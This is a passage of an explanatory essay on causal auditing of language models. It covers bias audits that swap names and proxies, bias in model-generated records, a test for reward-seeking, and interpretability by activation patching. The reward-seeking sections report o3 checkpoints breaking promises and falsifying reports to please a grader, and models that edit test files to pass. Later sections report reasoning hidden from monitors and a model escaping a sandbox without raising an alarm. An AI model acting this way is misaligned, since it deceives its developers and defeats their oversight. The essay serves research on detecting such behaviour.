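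The format of the audit affected the rankings about as much as demographics did. Being listed first improved a file's rank by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049, though the data can't establish which effect is larger. The models always ranked the four files equally when only the names differed, and also when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed. When asked what such a request was for, they called it a fairness or bias test 89 percent of the time. These ties can't be used to infer the models' preferences, so Vohra and Ravikiran relied on a disguised version that mixed strong and weak files. Only 2 percent of the models' open-ended answers identified that version as a fairness test.

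Their own audit also produced a false alarm. One rewording of the instructions seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points, but the schedule had put Black names on weaker applications. When they compared ratings of the same applications, the effect was −0.01.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, also found little evidence of such bias. In their larger study, 24 configurations of 17 models assessed patients whose race and sex the prompt either stated or signalled by name. None of 1,386 comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for all the tests in the study. When they corrected for each model's tests separately, a few differences remained significant, and these favoured Black patients. The evidence that bias is small is stronger for pain ratings than for opioid decisions, where a smaller study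 of four models could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points.

Responses varied far more between configurations than between patients. The share of responses that gave the same white male patient the high opioid dose ranged from 6 to 93 percent, depending on the configuration. Young and Matthews recommend testing each configuration that will be used and measuring how often a model changes its answer when the prompt stays the same.

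### Whether the findings conflict

The audits changed different things:

| Audit | What it changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vohra and Ravikiran | The name | None of 36 comparisons significant |
| Young and Matthews | Stated race and sex, or the name | None of 1,386 comparisons significant |
| Wu and Xiao | Four numeric proxies together | Shifts of 21 to 29 points |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Neighbourhood income and minority share | Gaps of up to 20.6 points |

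Changing a name tests only the path from race through the name to the decision, while changing fields such as address, job and insurance tests other paths. For example, the linear ticket formula gives no weight to names, so an auditor who changed only customers' names would measure an effect of zero, even though the forbidden effect through postcode and device is 1.1 points.

Two of the studies tested GPT-5.6 Terra, which allows a more direct comparison. The model shifted by more than 20 points when Wu and Xiao swapped its numeric proxies, but showed no significant preference between names in Vohra and Ravikiran's study. The choice of model therefore can't explain the whole difference. However, the two studies used different tasks and settings, and Vohra and Ravikiran switched off the model's reasoning.

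Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared different cues for a user's race within a single study, *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They sent three models 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary and legal advice, and signalled race by name, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement. For each cue, they measured how much the answer to each question changed from the answer given without a cue. The changes for Black names and white names had a correlation of about 0.99, and the average answers were also nearly equal. The changes for two different cues for the same race had a correlation of only about 0.66. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some cues seemed to favour Black users and others white users.

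A null result for names is therefore weak evidence about other cues. But an effect from another cue may not be due to race, since rewriting a question in a dialect also changes its grammar and vocabulary. The ticket company has a similar problem with wealth. *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) found that stating a patient's socioeconomic status changed how urgently all three models tested (GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash) treated the same symptoms. A US postcode reliably changed the result only in Gemini Flash. An auditor who had tested only postcode on one of the other two models might have wrongly concluded that wealth did not affect its answers.

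Different paths may not be the whole explanation, because Agarwal and colleagues tested only small models, and larger ones might treat the same mortgage applications differently. Measuring several paths in the same records would help. Yu, Park and Moon (2026) do this in *PopResume*, using 60,800 résumés whose details follow US population statistics. They separate the effect of race or gender through education and experience, which they treat as permitted, from the effect through name and address. They report that this reveals patterns of discrimination that overall gaps between groups conceal.

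Their method also handles the earlier version of the ticket model that multiplied tier by postcode score. In that version, the postcode effect was 0.8 or 1.2, depending on which tier value the auditor used. Yu and colleagues would calculate it both ways and report the average, 1.0. The effect through tier, averaged the same way, would be 0.7, and the two add up to the total effect of 1.7. However, their résumés give only the applicant's state as an address, so the audit can't detect the kind of neighbourhood effect found in the mortgage study.

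### When the model also supplies the facts

In the audits above, the prompt describes a person and the model judges them. Language models can also make up people, for example if the ticket company needs fictional customers for testing its software. If the wealthy fictional customers have more urgent faults, the pattern might come from real customers or from the model's own assumptions.

Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, separates the two by replacing parts of the real world with the model's version, one part at a time. One of his examples is the effect of race on monthly marijuana use:

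1. Start with real survey records of race, sex, age, education, income and marijuana use.
2. Keep everything real except marijuana use, and let the model supply that.
3. Keep only race, sex and age real. The model writes a story that supplies the rest, and another language model reads the values off the story.
4. Let the model generate the whole record.

At each stage Plečko calculates the direct, indirect and spurious effects that Zhang and Bareinboim defined. An effect that stays the same throughout matches the real-world effect. If an effect changes at some stage, the change comes from the part the model has just taken over. The changes add up exactly to the difference between the real gap and the generated one, but replacing the parts in another order could divide that difference differently.

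Plečko applied this to ten open-weight models and three US surveys from 2023, covering drug use, diabetes and salaries. In the drug survey, Black and Hispanic people were 3.8 percentage points less likely than white people to use marijuana monthly along the direct path, which leaves out differences in sex, age, education and income. When Gemma 3 27B supplied education, income and marijuana use, they were 4.3 points more likely to use it along that path, a shift of 8.1 points away from the survey data. Qwen 3.5 27B erred in the other direction on diabetes. Along the direct path, the rate for Black and Hispanic people was 5.7 points higher than for white people in the survey, but 1.8 points lower in the records the model generated.

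Some of the real effects put the minority group, or women in the salary data, at a disadvantage. Depending on the model, 15 to 44 percent of the generated versions of these effects were larger than the real ones, and 7 to 44 percent had the opposite sign. These percentages include changes within the margin of error, so the individual cases are better evidence. Models from the same developer were no more alike than expected by chance.

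Okanović and colleagues try to remove such effects by not letting the language model choose the facts. Their method, causally fair generation, uses survey data to estimate how the requested characteristics are related, and the user chooses which effects of the protected attribute to remove. The method then draws a record from the adjusted population and prompts the language model to write a story with those values. If the story gets a value wrong, the method prompts the model again.

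The user can remove the direct, indirect or spurious effect separately and exempt permitted paths, which is simplest when the list of permitted variables is backward closed. If the user removes every effect of sex and the causal assumptions are right, people of the same age have the same distribution of education, jobs and salaries whatever their sex. If someone then supplies a person's age, job and salary and asks for their sex, the job and salary no longer influence the answer.

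Okanović and colleagues tested the method with four language models on three surveys and a synthetic population. When they removed every effect, the 95 percent interval for the remaining gap included zero in all 20 comparisons. When they allowed the path through education, a larger salary gap remained, as intended. They ran each setting only once, and an interval that includes zero can also include a small nonzero gap.

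The method corrects the stories without changing the language models. It chooses the facts before a model starts writing, so these results show only that the models can put given facts into a story. They may still have their own associations. The method would not fix the ticket sorter, because the sorter judges real customers whose records already exist.

### What this approach can do at scale

These audits need no access to a model's weights or training data, and an auditor can run them in large numbers. Agarwal and colleagues collected 267,936 mortgage decisions on a single graphics processor. The audits work well when the input consists of named fields, because the auditor can swap a group of fields and leave the rest unchanged. They are much less reliable for the text of a ticket, where signs of wealth are mixed with information about the fault.

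Asking a model for its reasons does not reliably reveal proxy reliance. In *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, the models' stated reasoning mostly left out the influence of socioeconomic status, and instructing them to avoid bias did not remove that influence.

Swapping fields measures how much a model relies on a proxy, but does not explain why. Wu and Xiao found nearly flat slopes, so the models probably did not use the proxies mainly because they predicted risk. The label test suggests that a habit of reading scales is part of the cause. A test of pursuit would have to change how well a field reveals wealth without changing how well it predicts urgency. Wu and Xiao varied how closely the proxies tracked the hidden group in some of their example sets, but this did not test pursuit because no model could have a goal concerning that group.

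## Testing whether a frontier model serves its grader

During reinforcement learning, an automatic process called the grader scores a language model's outputs, and training strengthens whatever scores highly. A model can therefore end up aiming for the grader's approval instead of what its developers or users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. They also count evaluations and the monitors that watch a deployed model as graders.

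Suppose the ticket company trains two language models with a grader that gives high scores for putting urgent faults first, which is also what the company wants. The first model puts them first because the company wants this, and the second because the grader rewards it. Their queues are identical. Then a software bug makes the grader reward putting short tickets first. If both models learn of the bug, the first still starts with urgent faults, while the second switches to short tickets.

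Varied training can usually break a correlation like this. The CoinRun agent that ran to the end of the level would have lost reward if its trainers had moved the coin around. But as Højmark and colleagues point out, a reward-seeker that correctly anticipates the grader gets full reward on every training task, however varied, so training cannot penalise it.

A model can earn high reward without being a reward-seeker. In an earlier OpenAI experiment, a program playing a boat-racing game drove in circles, hitting targets for points instead of finishing the race. It exploited its reward but had no concept of a grader, so it does not meet the definition.

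### Teaching two copies of a model opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues, who work at the safety lab Apollo Research and at OpenAI, change what a model believes about its grader and observe whether its behaviour follows:

1. Choose a feature of computer code that has two equally good forms. For example, a Python program can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer loop.
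2. Invent a world in which the grader prefers comprehensions and another authority prefers loops, and a second world in which the preferences are the other way round.
3. Have a language model write about 4,600 documents on each authority's preference, such as news articles, memos and academic papers.
4. Train one copy of the model under test on the documents from the first world, and another copy on those from the second.
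5. Give both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning either authority's preference, and count how often each uses comprehensions.

The result is the contrastive gap:

gap = R(grader prefers comprehensions, other prefers loops) − R(grader prefers loops, other prefers comprehensions)

R is the share of answers that use comprehensions. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues usually convert each rate to log-odds, log(R/(1 − R)), before subtracting, because a rate that starts near 0 or 100 percent has little room to move. They repeat the test for quotation marks and error handling, and compare the grader with three other authorities: the users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership, and European Union law, which they expected to have little influence on coding. The documents describe only what each authority prefers, not how any AI model behaves,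 so a model can't produce a gap by imitating behavior described in them.

An earlier version of the test failed because it described only one authority's preference. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that an EU regulation required comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership would want to comply, so it used them. A model that serves its users could likewise infer their wishes from the grader's. Giving the two authorities opposite preferences blocks this inference.

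Højmark and colleagues also tried stating both preferences in the prompt, which takes much less work. On checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, the prompt version showed no growth in the gap during training, while the document version showed a clear rise. They reject the prompt version partly because they expected a rise, which is a weak reason when two methods disagree. Their better reason is that a prompt setting two authorities against each other looks like a test. GPT-5.5 sometimes recognised it as one and wrote the code that users would prefer.

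Models seem less likely to notice beliefs that come from training documents. In a scan of about 80,000 responses, Højmark and colleagues found only one in which a model wondered whether the information was a red herring. The scan could detect only doubts that a model wrote down.

### Checking the test on models with known targets

To check whether the test identifies the right authority, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. One learned to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favoured the preferences of whoever it was trained to please. When the grader and users had conflicting preferences in the documents, the version trained to please the grader used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often if the grader preferred them.

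The results were less clear for the version trained to serve users, which slightly favoured the grader on the other three sets of tasks. The original gpt-oss-120b favoured the grader on all four sets, and training moved it towards users on each. Højmark and colleagues attribute the unclear results to this version's weak training, which is plausible, but they proposed that explanation after seeing the results. At the least, the test detected a change in a model's loyalties better than it showed which authority the model put first.

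A more independent check used two models from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. Redwood had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on programming tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the files that tested their code. A model could learn this behaviour, called reward hacking, as a narrow trick. Højmark and colleagues measured how far each model's use of comprehensions on short Python tasks shifted towards the grader, averaged over the three other authorities. The training raised this shift from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models had probably learned something broader than the trick. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b was the stronger reward-seeker of the two.

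### What happened during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then tested four saved versions (checkpoints) from a training run of o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader rose from the earliest checkpoint to the latest against all three other authorities. The rise was clear on short Python tasks but uneven elsewhere. On tasks that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, they estimated only a 17 percent probability that the grader's gap over users had risen.

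Coding style is harmless, so they also ran a test in which following the grader meant lying. The model needs a file-editing tool to finish its task, but it must promise a supervisor never to use the tool in order to get access. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

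| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern. In one transcript from the late checkpoint, which the team picked as a vivid example, the model recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, made a promise and broke it.

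These tests come closer to showing pursuit than swapping a customer's postcode does. A model that changes its coding style when the other style starts to earn approval behaves as the ticket model would if it switched from postcode to card type. In the honesty test, the late checkpoint switched to the behavior that earned approval even though the developers had said they wanted the opposite.

### One gap, two causal paths

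The documents reverse the grader's preference and the second authority's preference together, so the two copies differ in their beliefs about both. Each belief can affect the code, and the gap between the copies combines both causal effects.

Let g be the grader's pull on the model's choice, d the other authority's pull, and b everything else that affects it, all in log-odds. If the pulls simply add up, then:

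- first copy: b + g − d
- second copy: b − g + d
- gap: 2(g − d)

The gap therefore measures the grader's influence minus the other authority's. A model with g = 1 and d = 0 has the same gap as one with g = 3 and d = 2, although the grader's influence is three times as strong in the second. The gap can be zero even when the grader has a strong influence, if the other authority's influence is equally strong. A positive gap does mean that the grader has some influence, unless the model tends to do the opposite of what the other authority wants.

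An auditor could isolate the grader's influence by training two more copies, one on documents in which both authorities prefer comprehensions and one on documents in which both prefer loops. The difference between the two copies in which the other authority prefers loops would then be (b + g − d) − (b − g − d) = 2g, which depends only on the grader. For each o3 checkpoint, Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies for the coding-style test, all on documents in which two authorities disagreed. Adding copies in which they agree would double the number to 72. The extra copies would also show whether the two influences are additive, which they might not be if a model follows users' preferences only when it predicts that the grader has none.

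Three of the six existing pairings leave out the grader and compare users, the leadership and EU law with one another. The gaps in these three pairings changed comparatively little during training, so o3 had not simply become more responsive to whatever its documents described. But each pairing measures only the difference between two authorities' pulls, so all six would change in the same way if the grader's pull rose by 1 or if the other three pulls each fell by 1.

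EU law helps to choose between these explanations. If it had almost no influence on the model at the start, it had little to lose, so the grader's growing lead over it must come mostly from the grader gaining influence. Users' influence probably also grew slightly relative to EU law's (Højmark and colleagues put the probability at 98 percent), which is hard to reconcile with a general collapse in everyone else's influence. The argument depends on EU law starting with almost no influence, which nobody measured separately.

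Højmark and colleagues report no pairings without a grader for the honesty test, so the gap of 4.2 could mean that the grader's influence on the model grew, that the leadership's shrank, or both. Any of these would be bad news for the developers, because the late checkpoint sides with the grader against them far more than the early one does. But only an increase in the grader's influence would count as growth in reward-seeking as Højmark and colleagues define it. The coding-style results make that explanation more likely, because the leadership's influence did not fall relative to that of EU law there.

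Belief transfer can also return when the documents leave out an authority. If they set OpenAI's grader against users, a model that serves the leadership might guess that the leadership agrees with the grader, and follow the grader for that reason. Documents that set the grader against the leadership rule this out but leave users' wishes open, so no pairing fixes the model's beliefs about both the leadership and users.

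### What the documents change besides beliefs

Before any document training, the late checkpoint broke its promise about 87 percent of the time. The rate barely changed in the copy that learned that the grader rewards completion, so almost all of the gap between the two copies came from the one that learned the opposite. This may be because the checkpoint already assumed that its grader rewards completion, but the rate also had little room to rise.

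In the early checkpoint, both copies broke their promises much less often than the original did. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading thousands of documents about honesty makes a model more honest regardless of what the grader rewards. This would change b in the equations above, but b cancels out of the gap if the documents affect both copies equally. The separate rates of 87 and 9 percent would still include the effect, because both copies have read the documents. Halfway between those rates in log-odds is 45 percent, about half the original rate.

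The training can also weaken the goal the auditor wants to measure. Before training, the three versions of gpt-oss-120b with known targets acted for their target authority in 67 to 72 percent of held-out cases. Afterwards they did so in 37 to 46 percent, though still about three times as often as they acted for either alternative. Højmark and colleagues did not broadly compare the models' behavior on unrelated tasks before and after training, so other side effects may have gone unnoticed.

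A more serious complication is that the models seldom mention both preferences. In their written reasoning on coding tasks, the o3 checkpoints mentioned almost only the grader's preference. A model that remembers only the grader's preference has not chosen the grader over its developers by following it.

Højmark and colleagues tried to control for better recall of the documents by keeping only responses that correctly recalled at least one preference and got none wrong. The average gap still grew in all three pairings with the grader, so better recall can't be the whole explanation. However, a response that recalled only the grader's preference would pass this filter. Requiring both preferences would be stricter but might leave almost no responses to analyse.

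Selective recall may itself be a symptom of reward-seeking. The version of gpt-oss-120b that served OpenAI's leadership correctly recalled EU law's preference only 27 percent of the time, but nearly always did so when trained only on the documents about EU law. In some of its wrong answers, it recalled both preferences, considered what the leadership would like to hear, and gave that answer. All three versions recalled their own target's preference best. If o3's goal makes the grader's preference easier to recall, adjusting for recall would remove part of the effect the auditor is looking for.

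### Where the result applies

Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. For example, a model might think about graders when it writes code in a setting that resembles its training, but rely on ordinary politeness in conversation. Most of their tasks were short programming exercises, and the trend comes from one training run, so the results may not hold for long research projects or other models.

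Whatever the task, if a new model showed no gap, an auditor would not know whether it ignored its grader or had just not absorbed the documents. The team had to adjust its documents and training many times before the test worked reliably, and even then, on complicated tasks, models often failed to use what they had learned.

The test also can't show whether approval is the model's final goal or a means to another one, such as avoiding changes to its own objectives. Both kinds of model follow the grader when its preference changes, but they might behave differently if its scores had no consequences. An auditor could train another pair of copies on documents saying that the grader still gives scores but that nobody will ever use the scores to modify or replace a model. If the gap between the copies disappeared, the model probably wanted approval for its consequences. The result would be misleading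 if the model doubted the documents, and it has more reason to doubt this claim than one about list comprehensions.

### Why the model's own reasoning is not enough

Højmark and colleagues found that an auditor will miss cases by only looking for mentions of the grader in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. On tasks designed to tempt a reward-seeker, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 percent. They also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

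A model can also think about its grader and then ignore it, so a mention of the grader doesn't prove that the model is serving it. The late o3 checkpoint speculated about tests and oversight more than the early one, often at such length that it was hard to tell which consideration had determined its action. The contrastive test avoids these problems by comparing what the two copies do.

Written reasoning is also becoming a poorer guide as models improve. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6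 Astra wrote no steps when solving mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Working out what a grader wants is often much easier than such a problem, so a model may not need to write down that reasoning.

Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought even when told they were being monitored. In AISI's later tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out content on request, but still had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. As 凤凰网科技 notes, those models were following explicit instructions, and AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

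In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models that predict text better after their initial training can do more reasoning without writing it down, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase control over what the written reasoning reveals. This is a problem for auditors because reward-seeking in o3 also grew during reinforcement learning. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes documentation in which OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

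Watching only a model's actions also has limits. AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a restricted environment, while a monitor checked what they did but not what they wrote. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. This was a pre-release version without its safeguards, and the figure excludes the many runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

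### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues show that reward-seeking grew during one training run, but their experiment does not explain why. Van der Weij and colleagues, in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), offer a mathematical account of how traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

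A much cruder calculation shows the idea. Suppose a model can handle each kind of task either with a trick that works only on that kind or by reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader will reward. Both always earn full reward. Each training step doubles the weight of every strategy that works on that step's task. Reward-seeking starts with a thousandth of the weight of each trick, and training lasts 24 steps.

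| Kinds of task | Doublings of each trick | Doublings of reward-seeking | Final weight of reward-seeking relative to a trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 12 | 24 | about 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | about 262 |

When a model trains on one kind of task, reward-seeking never becomes as strong as the trick specific to that task. With four kinds, training reinforces each trick on only a quarter of the tasks but reinforces reward-seeking on all of them.

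*Physics of RL*, an earlier post with its own toy model, similarly concluded that enough variety in training could make reward-seeking dominant by the end, however unlikely it was at the start. The starting point still matters, because real training can reinforce only what a model tries. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines this "rich-get-richer" effect, in which training amplifies the tendencies a model already has. A reward-seeking strategy a model almost never tries might therefore get much less reinforcement than the table assumes.

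A reader of *Physics of RL* objected that arithmetic also works across many environments and is not reward-seeking. The theory predicts that general strategies will spread, including the reasoning skills that developers want. Reward-seeking has an advantage over narrow tricks, but it may have none over a general habit of doing what the user asked if both earn the same reward. It would have an advantage wherever the grader makes mistakes, because doing what the user asked would then earn less reward.

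The o3 results fit the prediction but don't test it, because they come from a single run and the team did not vary the mix of tasks. A direct test would be to train several copies of one model on different numbers of environments, using the same amount of compute for each, and then measure the contrastive gap in each copy.

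## Looking inside the model for the forbidden path

Højmark and colleagues changed what copies of a model believed and compared what the copies did. An auditor who has a model's weights can also examine the computation that produces its behaviour. That computation is a causal graph, in which each node is a calculation and each arrow carries one node's result to another. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues point out in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that the difficulties are almost the opposite of the usual ones in causal analysis. The auditor knows every equation exactly, can read every variable and can intervene as often as necessary, but the variables between the input and the output have no obvious meaning.

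With access to the model's internals, investigators can answer questions that are hard to answer by editing inputs. Suppose the company lets its ticket sorter, a language model, use postcodes to recognise local network outages, but not to guess who is wealthy. Changing the postcode in a record may affect both inferences. The permitted and forbidden paths start at the same words and end at the same ranking, and separate only inside the model.

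### Copying activations from one run to another

Most language models are transformers, which process text in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between words, and an MLP, a small network that processes each word's information separately. Heads and MLPs read from a running total called the residual stream and add their outputs to it. The numbers a head or MLP outputs for a particular text are its activations.

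Activation patching copies some of these numbers from one run of the model into another. *PatchLens* (2026) gives a simple example:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and save the activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
3. Run the second prompt again, but replace the activations at one layer and one word with those saved in step 1.

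If the answer moves towards "Paris", the copied activations carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. For the ticket sorter, the prompts would be two versions of a record with different postcodes, one affluent and one modest.

Patching a component affects everything that later reads its output. As *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains, the result can look the same whether one component influences another directly or through a third. Path patching separates these cases by changing what only one chosen reader receives. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) used it to trace the influence of one attention head on another:

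1. Run the model on the original text and on an altered one, and save the activations of all heads.
2. Run the original text again. Give the sending head its activations from the altered text, and freeze every other head at its original activations. Save what the receiving head would have computed.
3. Run the original text once more, changing only the receiving head to the value saved in step 2.
4. Compare the output with the original output.

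Freezing the other heads blocks every route between the two that passes through another head. Routes through the MLPs stay open.

A toy network shows how this measures a path-specific effect. Its input x is 1 for an affluent postcode and 0 for a modest one. The first layer outputs 2x. The second layer adds x to the first layer's output and squares the sum. Priority is x plus the outputs of both layers, so it is 12 for the affluent postcode and 0 for the modest one. The table covers the affluent run with the first layer's output replaced on some of its connections by 0, its value for the modest postcode.

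| Where the first layer's output is set to 0 | Second layer's output | Priority | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Everywhere | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Only on its way to the second layer | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Only on its way to the final sum | 9 | 10 | 2 |

The second row shows the drop of 10 from ordinary patching, which path patching splits into 8 and 2. In the last two rows, the first layer's output has two values at once, which makes it a recanting witness. This is not a problem because the auditor has both runs, as with programs rerun on the same random seed.

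*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to any set of paths. When a node feeds several others, the researchers give each of them a separate copy of it, and they repeat this until every path has its own copy of the input. The auditor can then feed one text to the chosen paths and the other text to the rest. They show that the result is exactly Pearl's path-specific effect. Hidden common causes can't distort it, because the auditor sets the whole input and can record everything computed from it. But it covers only the path from the record to the ranking, so the effect of wealth on postcodes remains as uncertain as before.

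### Why the starting run matters

The auditor can also start from the modest run and give the first layer its value from the affluent run, 2. Priority then rises by 6, from 0 to 6, whereas removing the same value from the affluent run lowered priority by 10. The difference of 4 is an interaction between the first layer's output and x. The second layer squares their sum, so the first layer's output has more effect when x is 1.

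In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show that such interactions can arise throughout a transformer, because the residual stream always carries information around whichever component the auditor patches. They ranked attention heads by importance twice, once from each starting point. When the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996. With less similar prompts, the correlation fell as low as 0.10.

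Auditors should therefore make the smallest edit that changes the variable of interest. This conflicts with the need to change redundant proxies together, since a record with a new postcode, phone and payment card differs from the original in many ways. Patching in both directions at least lets auditors measure how large the interaction is. It also finds components that patching in one direction would miss. As with redundant input features, adding one of two redundant heads can show an effect that removing it doesn't, and the reverse is true when both heads are necessary.

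### Deciding which nodes to patch

An auditor has to test for where a model represents something like wealth or the grader, because attention heads aren't labeled. The auditor can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict wealth from the activations at some layer. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain information about wealth. Patching those activations can show whether they affect the ranking.

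Even then, the activations may represent something other than wealth. If every affluent postcode in the test records is outside the outage area and every modest one is inside it, any activation that distinguishes the two groups could represent either wealth or outages. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) makes the general point that, for a fixed list of candidate mechanisms, the internal states an experiment reaches determine which of them it can tell apart. An auditor can check this before looking at any outputs. Here the remedy is to add records from affluent postcodes with outages and modest postcodes without them.

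Explanations in terms of a few paths also tend to be incomplete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied how a two-layer model continues repeated text, for example by completing "N" as "Nathan" when that name has already appeared. On their scale, 0 percent means an explanation is as inaccurate as assuming the two heads thought to do this don't matter, and 100 percent means it reproduces the model's loss on every example. The standard explanation scored 28.2 percent, and adding paths through more first-layer heads raised this to 48.6 percent. These scores are averages, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest using the largest unexplained effect instead when rare failures matter. That measure would suit an auditor looking for a goal that affects only a few decisions.

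### When other components compensate

The obvious way to test a component is to remove it (ablation), but other components may then compensate. McGrath and colleagues ablated the layers of a 7-billion-parameter model one at a time while it completed 1,209 factual statements. When they replaced an attention layer's output with its output on an unrelated prompt, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer than before, which they named the Hydra effect. Some late MLPs that normally reduce support for the model's preferred answer also did so less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost support.

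An auditor who relied on ablation would badly underestimate such a layer's effect. If the layer added 10 points to a customer's priority and later layers restored 7 after its removal, the auditor would measure an effect of 3. Freezing the later layers at their original activations would recover the full 10, but the measurement would then leave out any effect the layer has through them.

Researchers have identified the components responsible for a similar case in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. When a sentence describes Mary and John going to a store and John giving someone a drink, three heads help the model choose "Mary" as the recipient. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the model's preference for the right name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backup heads too does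 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup head can be impossible to tell from an irrelevant head when heads are examined one at a time in the intact model. Their method therefore ablates each candidate twice, once with the three main heads present and once with them removed, and ranks candidates by how much their effect grows. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40 percent, so the method was not simply responding to damage in general. The method requires the auditor to know the main components already.

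*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some apparent repair comes from opposition between components that already exists in the intact model, not from a backup. Suppose one head adds 10 points to the priority and a later head responds by subtracting 4. Removing the first head also removes the subtraction, so the priority falls by only 6, and it looks as if something has restored 4 points. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer in much of the network partly reverses what the previous layer added, even when nothing has been removed. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this pattern can't explain its backup heads. Auditors need to distinguish the two because a backup can keep the forbidden path open after the main component is removed, while a head that only subtracts cannot.

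Backups are not evidence of pursuit either, although they resemble a switch of proxies. In a simple grammatical task, GPT-2's backup heads take over after damage that never occurs in normal use. McGrath and colleagues don't know why the Hydra effect exists. They suggest that training may occasionally break components and so favor networks that still work without them, but they call this conjecture.

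### Several explanations of one network

Even a complete record of how a network responds to interventions may not determine what the network computes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The two-district ticket model follows the same rule when the customers it moves to the front are those whose contract does not match their district.

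Researchers looked for explanations of a network's behavior in two ways. First, they found every part of the network that could do the task alone and listed the ways to interpret each part's neurons as logic gates. There were 85 such parts, with an average of about 536 interpretations each. Second, they started from an algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as the algorithm's steps should. They found 159 perfect matches for just two candidate algorithms, including some for each.

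Some of these differences would matter in an audit. One algorithm for the rule picks out customers in district 1 with contract 0, picks out those in district 0 with contract 1, and combines the two groups. Another picks out everyone with a 1 for district, contract or both, then excludes those with both. If district 1 is the affluent one, the first algorithm has a step that singles out affluent customers with contract 0, and the second doesn't. An auditor who found only the first algorithm might report that step as a sign of a forbidden goal.

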